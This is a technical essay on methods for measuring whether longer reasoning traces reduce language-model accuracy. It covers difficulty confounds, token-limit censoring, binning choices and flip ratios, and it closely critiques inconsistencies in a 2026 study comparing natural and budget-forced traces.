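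Sorting results into ranges can also create a misleading pattern that the overall figures don't show. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) measured how often an error in a reasoning trace carried through to the answer. Overall, 33.5% of early errors did, compared with 27.4% of middle errors and 22.5% of late ones. Among traces with three or four steps left after the error, however, late errors carried through most often, at 30.6%. A late error with so few steps left must be in a short trace, and many of the short traces came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. On those tasks, 38.1% of such errors carried through, compared with 4.8% on GSM8K. The paper identifies this as Simpson's paradox, in which splitting data into groups with different mixes changes or reverses a trend.

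### Comparing traces for the same question

Comparing only traces that answer the same question removes differences in difficulty entirely. Ranking is one way to do this, and Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) used another in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* They generated 16 traces per question, subtracted the question's average length and accuracy from each trace's length and result, and correlated the differences. They left out questions that the model always or never solved, so their correlation doesn't cover those questions, but it also avoids the dilution that affects accuracy by rank.

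*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* rescaled lengths instead. For each AIME problem, it took 50 traces, set the shortest length to 0 and the longest to 1, and sorted the traces into five bins before averaging over problems. This keeps more information about length than ranking does, but one extreme trace can distort the scale. If 49 traces range from 6,000 to 11,000 tokens and one has 31,000, each bin is 5,000 tokens wide. The first bin contains 49 traces, the next three are empty, and the accuracy of the last depends on a single answer.

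He and colleagues measured how many standard deviations each trace lay from the average length of the correct traces for its question. On partially solvable questions, accuracy peaked close to that average. The scale itself may contribute to the peak. If a question has only four correct traces, none of them can lie more than 1.73 standard deviations from their average, so every trace further out must be wrong, even if length has no effect on accuracy. This effect weakens as the number of correct traces grows.

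These methods remove differences between questions, but they don't make length random. Two traces for the same question can differ in length because the model made a mistake in one and spent thousands of tokens trying to recover.

### What a token limit does to the longest range

Every natural trace has a length limit, set by the researcher or by the amount of text the model can handle. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats a response that reaches this limit as right-censored, a term from survival analysis. The recorded length is min(T, C), where T is the length at which the model would have stopped and C is the limit. For a censored response, we know that T is at least C, but not how much greater it is or whether the answer would have been correct.

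Scoring software usually marks an unfinished response wrong, though *GlyphBench* (2026) and *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) give credit if the output already contains the right answer. Either way, unfinished responses have the greatest recorded length, so they lower accuracy only in the last token range.

Suppose that 10 of the 70 long hard traces in the worked example reach the limit. The other 80 long traces yield 18 + 24 = 42 correct answers. With no limit, accuracy above 8,000 tokens would have been 51.1%. It is 42/90, or 46.7%, if the researcher counts the unfinished traces as wrong, and 42/80, or 52.5%, if the researcher drops them. Counting them as wrong exaggerates the decline, while dropping them understates it because they come from hard questions. *Seeing vs. Counting* therefore treats an analysis of finished responses as a check on its main results, not as a separate estimate.

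Dropping unfinished traces is right, though, when the token range has an upper limit. A trace still going at 16,000 tokens doesn't belong among natural traces of 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, because its natural length is over 16,000. Dropping unfinished traces is a problem only when the range is open, such as "more than 12,000".

The share of unfinished traces depends heavily on the benchmark. In *Budget Internalization*, Qwen3.5-4B failed to finish 67% of its AIME responses within about 16,000 tokens, 33% within 32,000 and 7% within 64,000. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, it finished almost all responses within 32,000. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, 45% of responses were still unfinished at 64,000. A limit that cuts off very few responses to science questions can therefore leave mostly unfinished traces in the longest token range for programming problems.

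*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* checked whether unfinished responses explain why long responses are so often wrong. It pooled results from six mathematics benchmarks and counted correct and incorrect responses at each length. Responses close to the limit of 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. But accuracy also declined with length among completed responses, and the pattern was especially clear above 10,000 tokens.

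This rules out the token limit as the whole explanation, but it doesn't address selection by difficulty. The six benchmarks differ widely in difficulty. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 84.9% on MATH-500 and 22.3% on AIME 2025. If AIME problems draw longer responses, pooling them with MATH-500 makes accuracy fall with length among completed responses, even if length doesn't reduce accuracy on either benchmark.

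A token limit also affects accuracy by rank. Su and colleagues allowed 8,000 tokens per response. On MATH, the incorrect responses of their two models averaged 6,106 and 6,521 tokens, so many of them probably hit the limit. These responses take the highest ranks, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that running out of tokens may cause some of the loss of accuracy there.

Forced traces don't have this problem, because the software makes the model produce an answer at every budget. In the longest range, a researcher may therefore be comparing forced traces that all have answers with natural traces, some of which don't.

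### Where to put the edges

A forced curve has a value at each budget, so the researcher must average several budgets to cover a range. Natural traces are distributed differently within that range. If their number halves with every additional 2,000 tokens, for example, those between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens would average about 13,550 tokens, while evenly spaced budgets would average 14,000. If accuracy falls with length, the forced traces will look slightly worse just because they are longer. In a range half as wide, the gap would be about 115 tokens instead of about 450. Zhou and colleagues' last range, from 12,000 to 16,000, is twice as wide as the ones before it.

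Narrow ranges have fewer traces, especially at great lengths. One remedy is to move the edges so that every range holds the same number of traces. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a related problem, measuring how far models' stated confidence departs from their accuracy, first with ten ranges of equal width and then with ten holding equal numbers of responses. The results were usually almost identical, but for one model on one benchmark the measured error was 0.074 with equal widths and 0.053 with equal numbers. With trace lengths, equal numbers would make the last range very wide, since the longest traces are few and far apart.

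Counting traces can also overstate how much evidence a range contains. Suppose 100 traces come from ten questions, and the model always solves five and never solves the rest. If the traces were independent, the standard error would be 5 points, but it is about 16 points because the real sample is ten questions. *GlyphBench* accounts for this by resampling whole problems when it calculates its margins of error, keeping all three attempts at a problem together.

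The choice of range edges can affect whether natural and forced traces appear to have similar accuracy. In the worked example, suppose 95 easy and 60 hard traces end below 12,000 tokens, and the long range is split there. Natural accuracy is 56.7% between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens and 45.6% above that, while forced accuracy is 52% in both. The single wide range averaged over this decline in natural accuracy, which doesn't occur in the forced traces. However, each new range has only 45 natural traces and a standard error of about 7 points, so an experiment of this size could easily miss the difference.

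## Counting answers that change between right and wrong

Accuracy in a token range is a total, so it can't show whether a model abandoned answers it already had. If ten questions go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right, the total stays the same. To see such changes, Zhou and colleagues compare a model's answer to each question at consecutive budgets, 500 tokens apart. A positive flip is a change from a wrong answer to the correct one, and a negative flip is a change from the correct answer to a wrong one. A change from one wrong answer to another counts as neither. The flip ratio is

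flip ratio = negative flips / positive flips,

and Zhou and colleagues read a ratio above 1 as a sign that further thinking is more likely to harm than help.

### Flips and accuracy are the same evidence

Let C(t) be the number of questions the model answers correctly at budget t, and let P and N be the numbers of positive and negative flips between t and a larger budget t′. A question that is right at both budgets, or wrong at both, adds nothing to the difference. Each positive flip adds one and each negative flip subtracts one, so

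C(t′) − C(t) = P − N.

The same holds over a longer interval, because the counts at the budgets in between cancel when we add up the steps.

If the flip ratio is above 1 over an interval, accuracy must therefore have fallen, and accuracy can fall only when negative flips outnumber positive ones. A researcher who reports both a ratio above 1 and a drop in accuracy is reporting the same finding twice. Flip counts add the number of answers that changed in each direction. If a model goes from 33 correct answers to 30, it may have lost three and gained none, lost four and gained one (a ratio of 4), or lost twelve and gained nine (a ratio of 1.33).

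Zhou and colleagues write that the ratio usually passes 1 slightly before accuracy starts to fall, because it is more sensitive to unstable answers. This cannot happen when both are measured on the same questions over the same interval. It can happen with the cumulative ratio they tabulate, which counts every flip from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens. Suppose accuracy is 50% at 7,000 tokens, 55% at 12,000 and 48% at 16,000. The cumulative ratio from 7,000 tokens is above 1 because accuracy ends lower than it started, even though it rises over the first 5,000 of those tokens.

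The identity also needs the same questions at both ends. Otherwise, accuracy can fall even when positive flips outnumber negative ones, as Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) show in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. They followed natural traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 367 MATH-500 problems and, every 512 tokens, measured accuracy among the traces still running. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, it fell by 8.3 points. The traces that kept running gained 8.5 points over the same steps, but those that finished and left the group were disproportionately correct, and their departure lowered accuracy by 16.8 points.

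### What aimless change would look like

We need to know what ratio we would see if answers changed at random before we can treat a ratio above 1 as evidence that a model's reasoning leads it to abandon correct answers.

Suppose a model has accuracy A at the start of an interval. Each correct answer has a chance a of being lost by the end, and each wrong answer has a chance b of becoming correct. The expected flip ratio is then

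Aa / ((1 − A)b).

If a and b are equal, the ratio is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 when accuracy starts at 30%, and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 when it starts at 60%. The model is equally unsteady in both cases, and the ratio is higher in the second only because more answers start out correct.

Real values of a and b can be far apart. *REIN* (2026), which trains models to reflect on a draft answer and to abstain when it is unreliable, reports that reflection made 22 of 2,454 correct drafts wrong (0.9%) and corrected 82 of 747 wrong ones (11.0%), a ratio of 22/82, or 0.27. At the same two rates, if the model started at 95% accuracy on a benchmark, the ratio would be about 1.55 and the same reflection would look harmful. Zhou and colleagues report that the ratio passes 1 at smaller budgets on easy problems than on hard ones. The formula predicts this even if the model is no more prone to overthink easy problems, so a and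 b are more informative than the ratio alone.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, work out what happens if such changes continue. They studied models that receive a question again together with their last answer, round after round, which is a simpler process than writing one long trace. In the notation used here, accuracy after a round is

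A′ = A(1 − a) + (1 − A)b.

If a and b stay constant, accuracy settles at b/(a + b), where the flip ratio is 1. A model's accuracy therefore falls if it starts above this level and rises if it starts below, even if the model doesn't change in how well it reviews its answers. Curves calculated from a single round matched the measured accuracy over five rounds well.

If a + b is less than 1, accuracy in this model approaches its final level from one side, so it can't rise and then fall. A curve that does both might mean that the chances change as the trace grows, which is what overthinking would mean. But constant chances can also produce this curve across a mixture of questions, if the reasoning model quickly gains right answers on some and slowly loses them on others.

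The number of possible answers also affects how b compares with a. Suppose a disturbance makes the model replace its answer with a different one at random. On a question with K possible answers, changing a correct answer always makes it wrong, but changing a wrong answer makes it right only one time in K − 1 on average, so b = a/(K − 1). AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so K = 1000 and b = a/999.

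| Accuracy at the start | Ratio if a = b | Ratio with 4 options | Ratio with 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.43 | 1.3 | 428 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1,499 |
| 90% | 9 | 27 | 8,991 |

No real model would reach the figures in the last column, because wrong answers aren't spread evenly over the thousand possible answers, and a model that alternates between two candidates, one of them right, will often return to the right one. Still, a disturbance that only makes the model more likely to change its answer should produce mostly negative flips on AIME. If "Wait" had only this effect, the flip ratio on forced traces would be high, and we would learn nothing from it about whether long reasoning causes errors.

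In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella and colleagues found that models lost a correct answer on 24% of the free-form questions they had solved at some point, compared with 11% of multiple-choice ones. They treat this gap as evidence against random change, but the baseline also predicts it. They expected random change to do at least as much damage on multiple choice, where a model can more easily hit the right option by luck and then lose it. However, on a four-option question, a random change after a loss restores the correct answer one time in three, while in free form it almost never does.

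### Where a natural trace gets its flips

Budget forcing produces an answer at every budget, so flips between right and wrong can be counted directly. A natural trace has only one answer, at its end, so a researcher has to decide what counts as an earlier answer before counting flips. Researchers usually do this in one of three ways, which count different things.

Most researchers force an answer at intermediate points. They copy the trace up to some point, cap the copy and record its answer, while the original continues undisturbed. The original reasoning stays natural, but the cap itself can cause wrong answers, which then appear as flips. If a model has effectively solved a problem but fails to give the answer when interrupted, its next correct answer looks like a positive flip. Such failures are plausible, since Jev was more accurate than the original models on the same cut traces in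 tests by Wang and colleagues.

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut traces from five models at every tenth of their length and recorded the most probable option at each cut on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy mostly rose along the trace, but Qwen3-8B's dropped substantially over the last tenth. In 27% of its traces, the model had written its answer in a mathematical box, and this formatting biased the forced answer towards option A. Those changes from right to wrong reflected how the experimenters read the answer rather than overthinking.

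The same team also checked that forced answers depend on the content of a trace. Full traces raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points over answering without any reasoning, while random text of the same length changed it by about 4 points in either direction. Reasoning copied from a different question changed it by between −18.4 and +3.0 points. So forced answers carry information about the reasoning, but irrelevant text can also change a model's answer from right to wrong.

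Between no reasoning and the full trace, the models went from right to wrong on 7–11% of GPQA Diamond questions and 4–5% of questions on MMLU-Pro, a broader benchmark with up to ten options per question. Some of the initial correct answers they lost on GPQA were probably lucky guesses, because the models scored only 31–42% without reasoning, not far above chance.

A forced answer may also differ from what the model would conclude if it continued. At 90 points where R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had a correct answer, Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a sentence into its reasoning that claimed an error and proposed a wrong answer. The model was right in only 32.2% of cases when forced to answer at once, but in 93.6% when allowed to continue, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. A count of forced answers would show many changes from right to wrong, followed by nearly as many from wrong to right,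 although the sentence hardly affected the final result.

The number of flips also depends on how often the researcher forces an answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin searched 240 traces for ones that had a correct answer early on but ended wrong. They found five when they forced an answer every 1,024 or 512 tokens, and seven when they forced one every 256. *Thinking Past the Answer* forces an answer at every line. On AIME 2025, where Qwen3's traces averaged 372 lines, a third of all questions had a correct answer at some line and a wrong one at the end. Checking more lines can raise this count but never lower it, because one correct guess is enough. The count also leaves out wrong answers that later became right, so it can't show whether continuing did more harm than good.

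The second way is to read the answers that the model states in its reasoning. *MamaReason* (2026), a study of clinical models, calls this a passive readout, as opposed to an active intervention. Nobody interrupts the model, so the cap cannot distort the results. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to find each line where a trace arrives at a candidate answer, in 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. In more than 90% of cases, the next candidate confirmed the one before. Changes from wrong to right mostly made up less than 2%, and the last answer was only 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than the first.

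Changes are so rare that a few extraction errors can distort the count. Human checkers accepted 94% of 426 extracted candidates, and the 6% error rate is higher than the rate of real corrections. A wrongly extracted candidate between two correct ones adds a negative flip and a positive flip that never happened. Counting stated answers also misses any change of mind before the first candidate, which Kang and colleagues found appears later in the trace on harder benchmarks. Forced answers might detect these earlier changes.

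Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, look for set patterns in traces, such as "the answer is X". They call it answer drift when a trace states the correct answer but ends on a wrong one. In two of their examples, a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model found the right answer to an AIME problem, tried other approaches and ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. Whether these count as negative flips depends on how the researcher scores unfinished traces.

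The third way is to count phrases like "actually" or "let me reconsider", as Zhou and colleagues did to look for second-guessing in natural traces. These phrases don't show whether the answer changed, or in which direction. For example, a model may write "wait" about a sign error that it corrects in the next line. Lee and colleagues counted hedging phrases in 960 traces on AIME 2024, grouped by length. They found about 0.5 per hundred words in both correct and incorrect traces, so the rate doesn't identify which traces went wrong.

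Counting phrases would be more useful alongside a record of answers. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) forces answers at intermediate steps and separately uses a second model to mark where the reasoning backtracks or reconsiders. With both for the same trace, a researcher can check how often a marked reconsideration coincides with a changed answer.

### Answers after every sentence

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, April 2026) contains the most detailed record of changing answers. The researchers split traces from Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B into sentences, then forced and recorded an answer after each one. This gave a sequence A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer before any reasoning. They did this for multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems with short numeric answers, search queries and software tool choices.

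The team defined a transient flip as a change of answer that lasts at most three sentences before the model returns to its earlier answer. Multiple-choice and numeric questions had roughly three transient flips per trace, ranging from one to nearly six depending on the model and task. Problems from AIME 2026 had seven. Sampling noise doesn't explain the flips on the multiple-choice and numeric questions, because the team recorded the most probable answer each time. Perhaps two answers were almost equally probable, and a sentence or two was enough to change which one ranked first.

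To remove brief changes, the team accepted a new answer only once it had held for k sentences in a row. On numeric questions, this cut the average number of changes from about eight per trace to about two, and on AIME 2026 from 14.3 to 2.1. Most changes in a sentence-by-sentence count are therefore too brief to affect the final answer. However, if a model changes its answer in the last sentence before it stops, the smoothed sequence misses the change and ends on a different answer from the one the model gave.

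The paper reports that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of queries overall. That average includes tool selection, where the unsmoothed answer changed in just 2.3% of traces. On numeric questions, it changed in 80.6% of traces.

Datta and colleagues count any change of answer, including from one wrong answer to another, so their results don't give a flip ratio, but they do show how brief changes would distort one. When a model leaves a correct answer and returns to it, it adds one negative flip and one positive flip. The difference between the two totals stays the same, as the identity requires, but the ratio moves towards 1. Suppose a set of traces has 12 lasting negative flips and 4 lasting positive ones, a ratio of 3. Twenty brief departures from correct answers raise the totals to 32 and 24, a ratio of 1.33. A ratio from answers taken after every sentence is therefore not comparable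 with one from budgets 500 tokens apart, even for the same traces.

### One trace or two runs

A flip is a change between right and wrong answers within one trace. If a model answers a question correctly in a run of 5,000 tokens and wrongly in a separate run of 12,000, it hasn't necessarily abandoned a correct answer, because the longer run may never have contained one.

When each budget is run separately, answers can change between right and wrong by chance. Suppose a researcher samples a new trace for each budget, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each of 60 questions whatever the budget. Between any two budgets, we expect 15 questions to go from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. Zhou and colleagues avoid this in principle by generating at temperature 0, which should make the trace at a larger budget repeat the one at a smaller budget up to the point where the software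 intervened.

Researchers can also restart a model from the middle of a trace. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) measures how often an answer survives such regeneration and distinguishes this from survival along a single trace. Zhou, Rong and Lin used restarts to estimate the chance of losing a correct answer. They chose 379 points where R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had a correct answer, regardless of how the trace ended, and sampled four new continuations from each. On average, 3.6% of the continuations ended with a wrong answer. At 348 of the points, all four kept the correct answer.

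At 12 of the 379 points, the original trace later changed its right answer to a wrong one. New continuations from those points kept the right answer 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% from the others. Right answers were unusually fragile at those 12 points, but nearly half the continuations still kept them, so a negative flip in one trace is partly due to chance.

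## The 2026 study that compared natural and forced traces

Zhou and colleagues compared natural and forced traces to check their own results. They posted *When More Thinking Hurts* in April 2026, and it appeared in July in the proceedings of ACL, a conference on computational linguistics. Most of the study uses forced traces. In a smaller experiment, they let the model end its own traces and found almost the same accuracy as with forced traces of the same length.

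The study's results for natural and forced traces match very closely, but several of its published figures contradict one another, and some differ greatly from other researchers' measurements of the same model. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the study is only weak evidence that forcing does not distort results.

### Results on forced traces

Zhou and colleagues used R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which they call R1-32B, as their main model. They compared it with s1-32B on questions from AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, using budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens.

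On AIME, R1-32B's accuracy peaked near 12,000 tokens and was 0.9 points lower at 16,000. On GPQA Diamond, both models' accuracy peaked at around 10,000 tokens. On MATH-500, the best budget grew with difficulty, from 1,000 tokens for level 1 problems to 7,500 for level 5.

The team also counted flips. The ratios for R1-32B rise steeply with the budget:

| Budget (tokens) | Flip ratio | 95% interval |
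|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.32 | 0.24 to 0.41 |
| 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.48 to 0.73 |
| 6,000 | 0.87 | 0.71 to 1.05 |
| 7,000 | 1.09 | 1.01 to 1.18 |
| 8,000 | 1.42 | 1.21 to 1.68 |
| 12,000 | 3.29 | 2.87 to 3.82 |
| 16,000 | 7.55 | 6.12 to 9.24 |

The ratio passes 1 at about 7,000 tokens. For s1-32B, it passes 1 at about 5,000, so the team concludes that s1-32B is more prone to overthinking.

The researchers read a random sample of 80 negative flips from R1-32B's AIME traces and sorted them by hand. In 54 of them (67.5%), the model openly reconsidered a correct answer and abandoned it. In 16 (20%), it tried another valid method but made a mistake carrying it out. In the other 10 (12.5%), the output became repetitive and the answer changed for no clear reason.

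In one example of open reconsideration, the model had the correct answer to a counting problem, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens, it had written "Wait, I should double-check", followed by reasoning that it had overcounted, and changed its answer to 198. The team labels this problem 7 from AIME 2024, but the official answers to problem 7 on that year's two exams are 540 and 699, so at least the label must be wrong.

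Sorting the flips doesn't show whether forcing caused them. In the counting problem, the "Wait" could have come from the model or the software. If the software added it just as the model was about to answer 220, the software started the reconsideration.

Zhou and colleagues also offer practical advice about cost. They score each budget t by its accuracy minus a charge for tokens,

U(t) = Acc(t) − λ × t/t_max,

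where t_max is the largest budget and λ sets how much tokens matter. With λ = 0.5, the best budget is about 6,000 tokens, which halves the computation and costs about 6% in accuracy. This advice doesn't depend on overthinking, because 6,000 tokens is well below the AIME peak. Between 6,000 and 12,000 tokens, more thinking still helps, just not enough to pay for itself. The advice could therefore hold even if the fall after 12,000 tokens were entirely an artefact.

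### The check on natural traces

To test whether budget forcing distorts results, the team ran R1-32B without it on 560 questions, the 500 in MATH-500 and 60 from AIME. On 312 of them (55.7%), the model wrote more than 8,000 tokens before stopping. The team then compared the accuracy of natural and forced traces in four token ranges.

| Token range | Natural accuracy | Forced accuracy | Difference (points) |
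|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000–8,000 | 54.2% | 53.8% | +0.4 |
| 8,000–10,000 | 52.1% | 52.4% | −0.3 |
| 10,000–12,000 | 49.8% | 50.1% | −0.3 |
| 12,000–16,000 | 47.3% | 48.2% | −0.9 |

The flip ratios were also similar, at 1.31 for natural traces and 1.42 for forced ones. Finally, the team searched the 312 long traces for phrases such as "wait", "actually" and "I made a mistake", and found at least one in 221 (71%). Those traces were 12% less accurate than the rest.

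Zhou and colleagues write that these experiments "confirm that overthinking occurs in natural model behavior". They note that they tested only open-weight models on mathematics and science, that more naturalistic methods could strengthen the finding, and that explaining why models overthink would require controlled interventions. They also observe that the model writes more on harder questions. That alone could produce the fall in the natural column, as the worked example of selection by difficulty showed.

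An appendix sorts all 560 natural traces by length. The last column, added here, gives the number of correct answers calculated from each percentage.

| Natural length (tokens) | Traces | Accuracy | Correct answers implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4,000 | 89 | 71.9% | 64 |
| 4,000–8,000 | 159 | 58.5% | 93 |
| 8,000–12,000 | 198 | 51.0% | 101 |
| Over 12,000 | 114 | 44.7% | 51 |

The figures in this table are consistent with each other. The four groups add up to 560, the two longer ones add up to 312, and every percentage corresponds to a whole number of correct answers.

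### Do the two sets of natural figures agree?

The first row, for traces of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, can't come from the sample of 312, because every trace in that sample is longer than 8,000 tokens. The team had all 560 traces and may have taken this row from traces outside that sample. The appendix gives 58.5% for traces of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so 54.2% for the first row is plausible if traces under 6,000 tokens did better.

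The third row is harder to explain. An accuracy of 49.8% requires at least 201 traces, because any score below one half among n traces is at least 1/(2n) below it, and a score that rounds to 49.8% is at most 0.25 percentage points below it. But the appendix has only 198 traces in the whole range from 8,000 to 12,000 tokens, and some of those must belong to the second row.

A figure of 49.8% would be possible if the team ran each question several times and averaged the results. But then the four-range comparison would have used more traces than the 560 in the appendix, although both are supposed to describe the same experiment.

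The fourth row is consistent with the appendix only if the natural runs had a higher token limit than the forced ones. The appendix has 114 traces longer than 12,000 tokens, 51 of them correct. The largest group of these traces that could give the row's 47.3% accuracy is 93, with 44 correct, so at least 21 traces must have run past 16,000 tokens.

### How much could these samples show?

In the appendix, traces over 12,000 tokens were 27 points less accurate than those under 4,000. This gap is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

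Among the long traces, however, the evidence of a decline is weak. Accuracy falls from 51.0% of 198 traces to 44.7% of 114, a difference of 6.3 points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.510 × 0.490/198 + 0.447 × 0.553/114) = 0.059,

or 5.9 points. A gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the model were equally accurate in both ranges. The check is about long traces in particular, so this is the part of the decline that it most needs to establish.

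The natural and forced columns agree surprisingly closely for samples this small. Even if forcing had no effect and the forced figures had no error, the natural figures would vary by chance, with standard errors of 4 to 5 points. All four would fall within 0.9 points of the forced figures less than once in about 2,000 experiments.

That calculation assumes that chance affects the two columns independently, which may be wrong. If the natural runs used temperature 0, as the forced ones did, the two traces for a question would be identical until the software intervened. If, in addition, the forced figure in each row covers only the questions whose natural traces fell in that row's range, a natural trace of 11,000 tokens would be compared with a forced one of 10,000 to 12,000. The two would share most of their text and usually end in the same answer.

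This would explain the close agreement, but it would also make the check much less informative, because forcing a trace to roughly its natural length hardly changes it. The results that need checking come from traces that the software extended far past their natural end.

### The forced column and the AIME curve

The same choice of questions might explain why forced accuracy falls in the check where it rises in the study's main AIME results. In the check, it drops from 53.8% to 48.2% across the four ranges. In the main AIME table, it is 53.8% at 8,000 tokens and 54.9% at 16,000. The team reports a fall of 0.9 points after 12,000 tokens, so accuracy must peak there at about 55.8%.

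Forced accuracy on a fixed set of questions can't do both, so the two sets of results must come from different questions. Adding MATH-500 to AIME doesn't seem enough to explain the difference, because MATH-500 problems are mostly easier and should raise accuracy at every budget. But if each row of the check covers different questions, forced and natural accuracy both fall because the later rows contain harder questions.

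The main AIME figures of 53.8%, 54.9% and 55.8% are impossible with 60 questions and one answer to each. Accuracy could then move only in steps of 1.67 points, so the possible scores in this range are 53.3% (32 correct), 55.0% (33) and 56.7% (34). The reported fall of 0.9 points equals about half a question.

Averaging over repeated runs could produce such figures, but getting both 53.8% and 54.9% would take at least twelve runs of every question. Repeated runs at temperature 0 should be nearly identical, so there would be little reason to do them. The team may have smoothed the curve instead, which would also give scores between the steps.

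Repeated runs would at least make small differences easier to trust. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested the same model on AIME dozens of times, and single runs scored from 60.0% to 80.0% on the 2024 questions and from 43.3% to 70.0% on the 2025 ones. Those runs used random sampling, so their scores varied more than we should expect between two budgets on one trace at temperature 0. Even so, a peak 0.9 points above the end of the curve is weak evidence that long reasoning harms a model.

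### The flip counts

From 8,000 tokens onwards, Zhou and colleagues count 43 positive flips and 61 negative ones, which gives the ratio of 1.42. The difference between the two counts equals the change in correct answers, so R1-32B should have had 18 fewer correct answers at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000. With one trace for each of the 60 AIME questions, accuracy would have fallen by 30 points, but it rose by 1.1 points.

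More runs would shrink the discrepancy but not remove it. With twelve runs of each question, losing 18 answers out of 720 would lower the score by 2.5 points, which is still a change in the wrong direction. Both figures could be right if the flips came from a different set of questions, but then we couldn't use the flips to learn what happened to the answers behind the AIME curve.

The counts also contradict their description. The team describes them as cumulative up to 16,000 tokens, so the count from 12,000 should be no larger than the count from 8,000, which also includes any flips between 8,000 and 12,000. Positive flips do decline as the starting budget rises, but negative flips increase.

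The ratios alone show this. The ratio of 7.55 at 16,000 tokens requires at least 83 negative flips and 11 positive ones. If counting from 8,000 tokens gives 61 negative flips, counting from a later point can't give 83. And since there are no budgets beyond 16,000, counting from there should give no flips.

Perhaps the description is wrong, and the team counted something else. Two other readings seem possible:

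- If each count runs from 500 tokens up to the given budget, negative flips can grow, but positive flips can't decline. A ratio above 1 at 8,000 tokens would also mean that the model was less accurate there than at 500, on problems where the study reports large gains from the early tokens.
- If each count covers only the interval that follows or precedes the given budget, negative flips can grow while positive ones decline. But then 61 losses against 43 gains around 8,000 tokens would mean that accuracy was falling there, some 4,000 tokens before the reported peak.

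Whichever interval the team used, positive and negative flips alternate within a trace, because a model that has lost a correct answer must find it again before it can lose it again. Negative flips can therefore exceed positive flips by at most one per trace. One trace for each AIME question would give 60 traces, and so an excess of at most 60. A ratio of 7.55 requires an excess of at least 72, so the flips must come from more than 60 traces.

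The evidence for a crossover at 7,000 tokens is also less firm than it looks. The appendix gives the p-value as 0.038 in the text and 0.014 in the table. The interval, 1.01 to 1.18, is about half as wide as the one at 6,000 tokens and well under half as wide as the one at 8,000. Because the counts are cumulative, the count at 7,000 should lie between those at 6,000 and 8,000, and so should its uncertainty. If the interval at 7,000 had a similar relative width to the other two, the ratio there would not differ clearly from 1.

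### What is a flip in a natural trace?

The natural flip ratio of 1.31 is hard to interpret because Zhou and colleagues don't say which earlier answers they compared with the final one.

They may have forced an answer at 8,000 tokens and compared it with the model's eventual answer. In that case, a ratio of 1.31 would mean that the 312 long traces were right more often at 8,000 tokens than at the end. This would be good evidence of natural overthinking, since the model would have written everything after 8,000 tokens itself. It would also be the opposite of what Zhou, Rong and Lin found when they followed R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B up to 16,384 tokens. Between 4,096 tokens and the end, accuracy among the traces still running improved by 7.9 points, although the 95% interval, from −4.4 to 21.8, includes the possibility of a decline.

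If the team instead read the answers that the model stated in its reasoning, the natural ratio could be based on very few flips, since models rarely replace one stated answer with another. The team reports no count of flips or interval for it. The interval around the forced ratio, 1.21 to 1.68, includes the natural ratio of 1.31, so the two are compatible. But without a count, we can't tell how far apart the ratios would have had to be for the check to fail.

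### Comparison with other measurements of the model

The appendix implies 309 correct answers out of 560, or 55.2%. This is far below R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's usual accuracy. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists its scores as 94.3% on MATH-500, 72.6% on AIME 2024 and 49.6% on AIME 2025. At those rates, the model would get about 508 answers right, or 91%.

The AIME questions can't account for the gap, because there are only 60 of them. Even if the model got them all wrong, its 309 correct answers would put it at 61.8% on MATH-500. Kou and colleagues independently measured 89.5% for the same model. A much smaller model in the same family, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, scores 83.9% in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*.

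Faulty scoring is a more likely explanation for the low accuracy than a low token limit. A limit would make long traces fail, but 25 of the model's 89 shortest traces were also marked wrong, presumably on some of the easiest questions. If the software failed to recognise correct answers written in an unexpected form, measured accuracy would be too low at every length. The same fault would also create false flips when the model wrote the same answer in a different form.

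The traces are also unusually long. In the appendix, 84% of them exceed 4,000 tokens. Zhou, Rong and Lin ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on only the harder MATH-500 problems (the 262 at levels 4 and 5), and just 37% of its traces reached their limit of 4,096 tokens.

The contrast is sharper among those harder problems alone. At least 252 of the 312 long traces must come from MATH-500, since AIME can supply no more than 60. Zhou and colleagues put 78% of the long traces at levels 4 and 5. Even if that share applies only to the MATH-500 traces, this model used more than 8,000 tokens on about 197 problems at those levels, or 75% of the total. The 7B model used more than about 4,000 tokens on little more than a third of them.

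The models differ in size, and prompts can change how much a model writes. Loops could explain some of the extra length, particularly if the natural runs used temperature 0. But a looping trace usually runs until it reaches the token limit, and 198 of these traces ended between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens. If neither number was the token limit, most of them probably ended normally.

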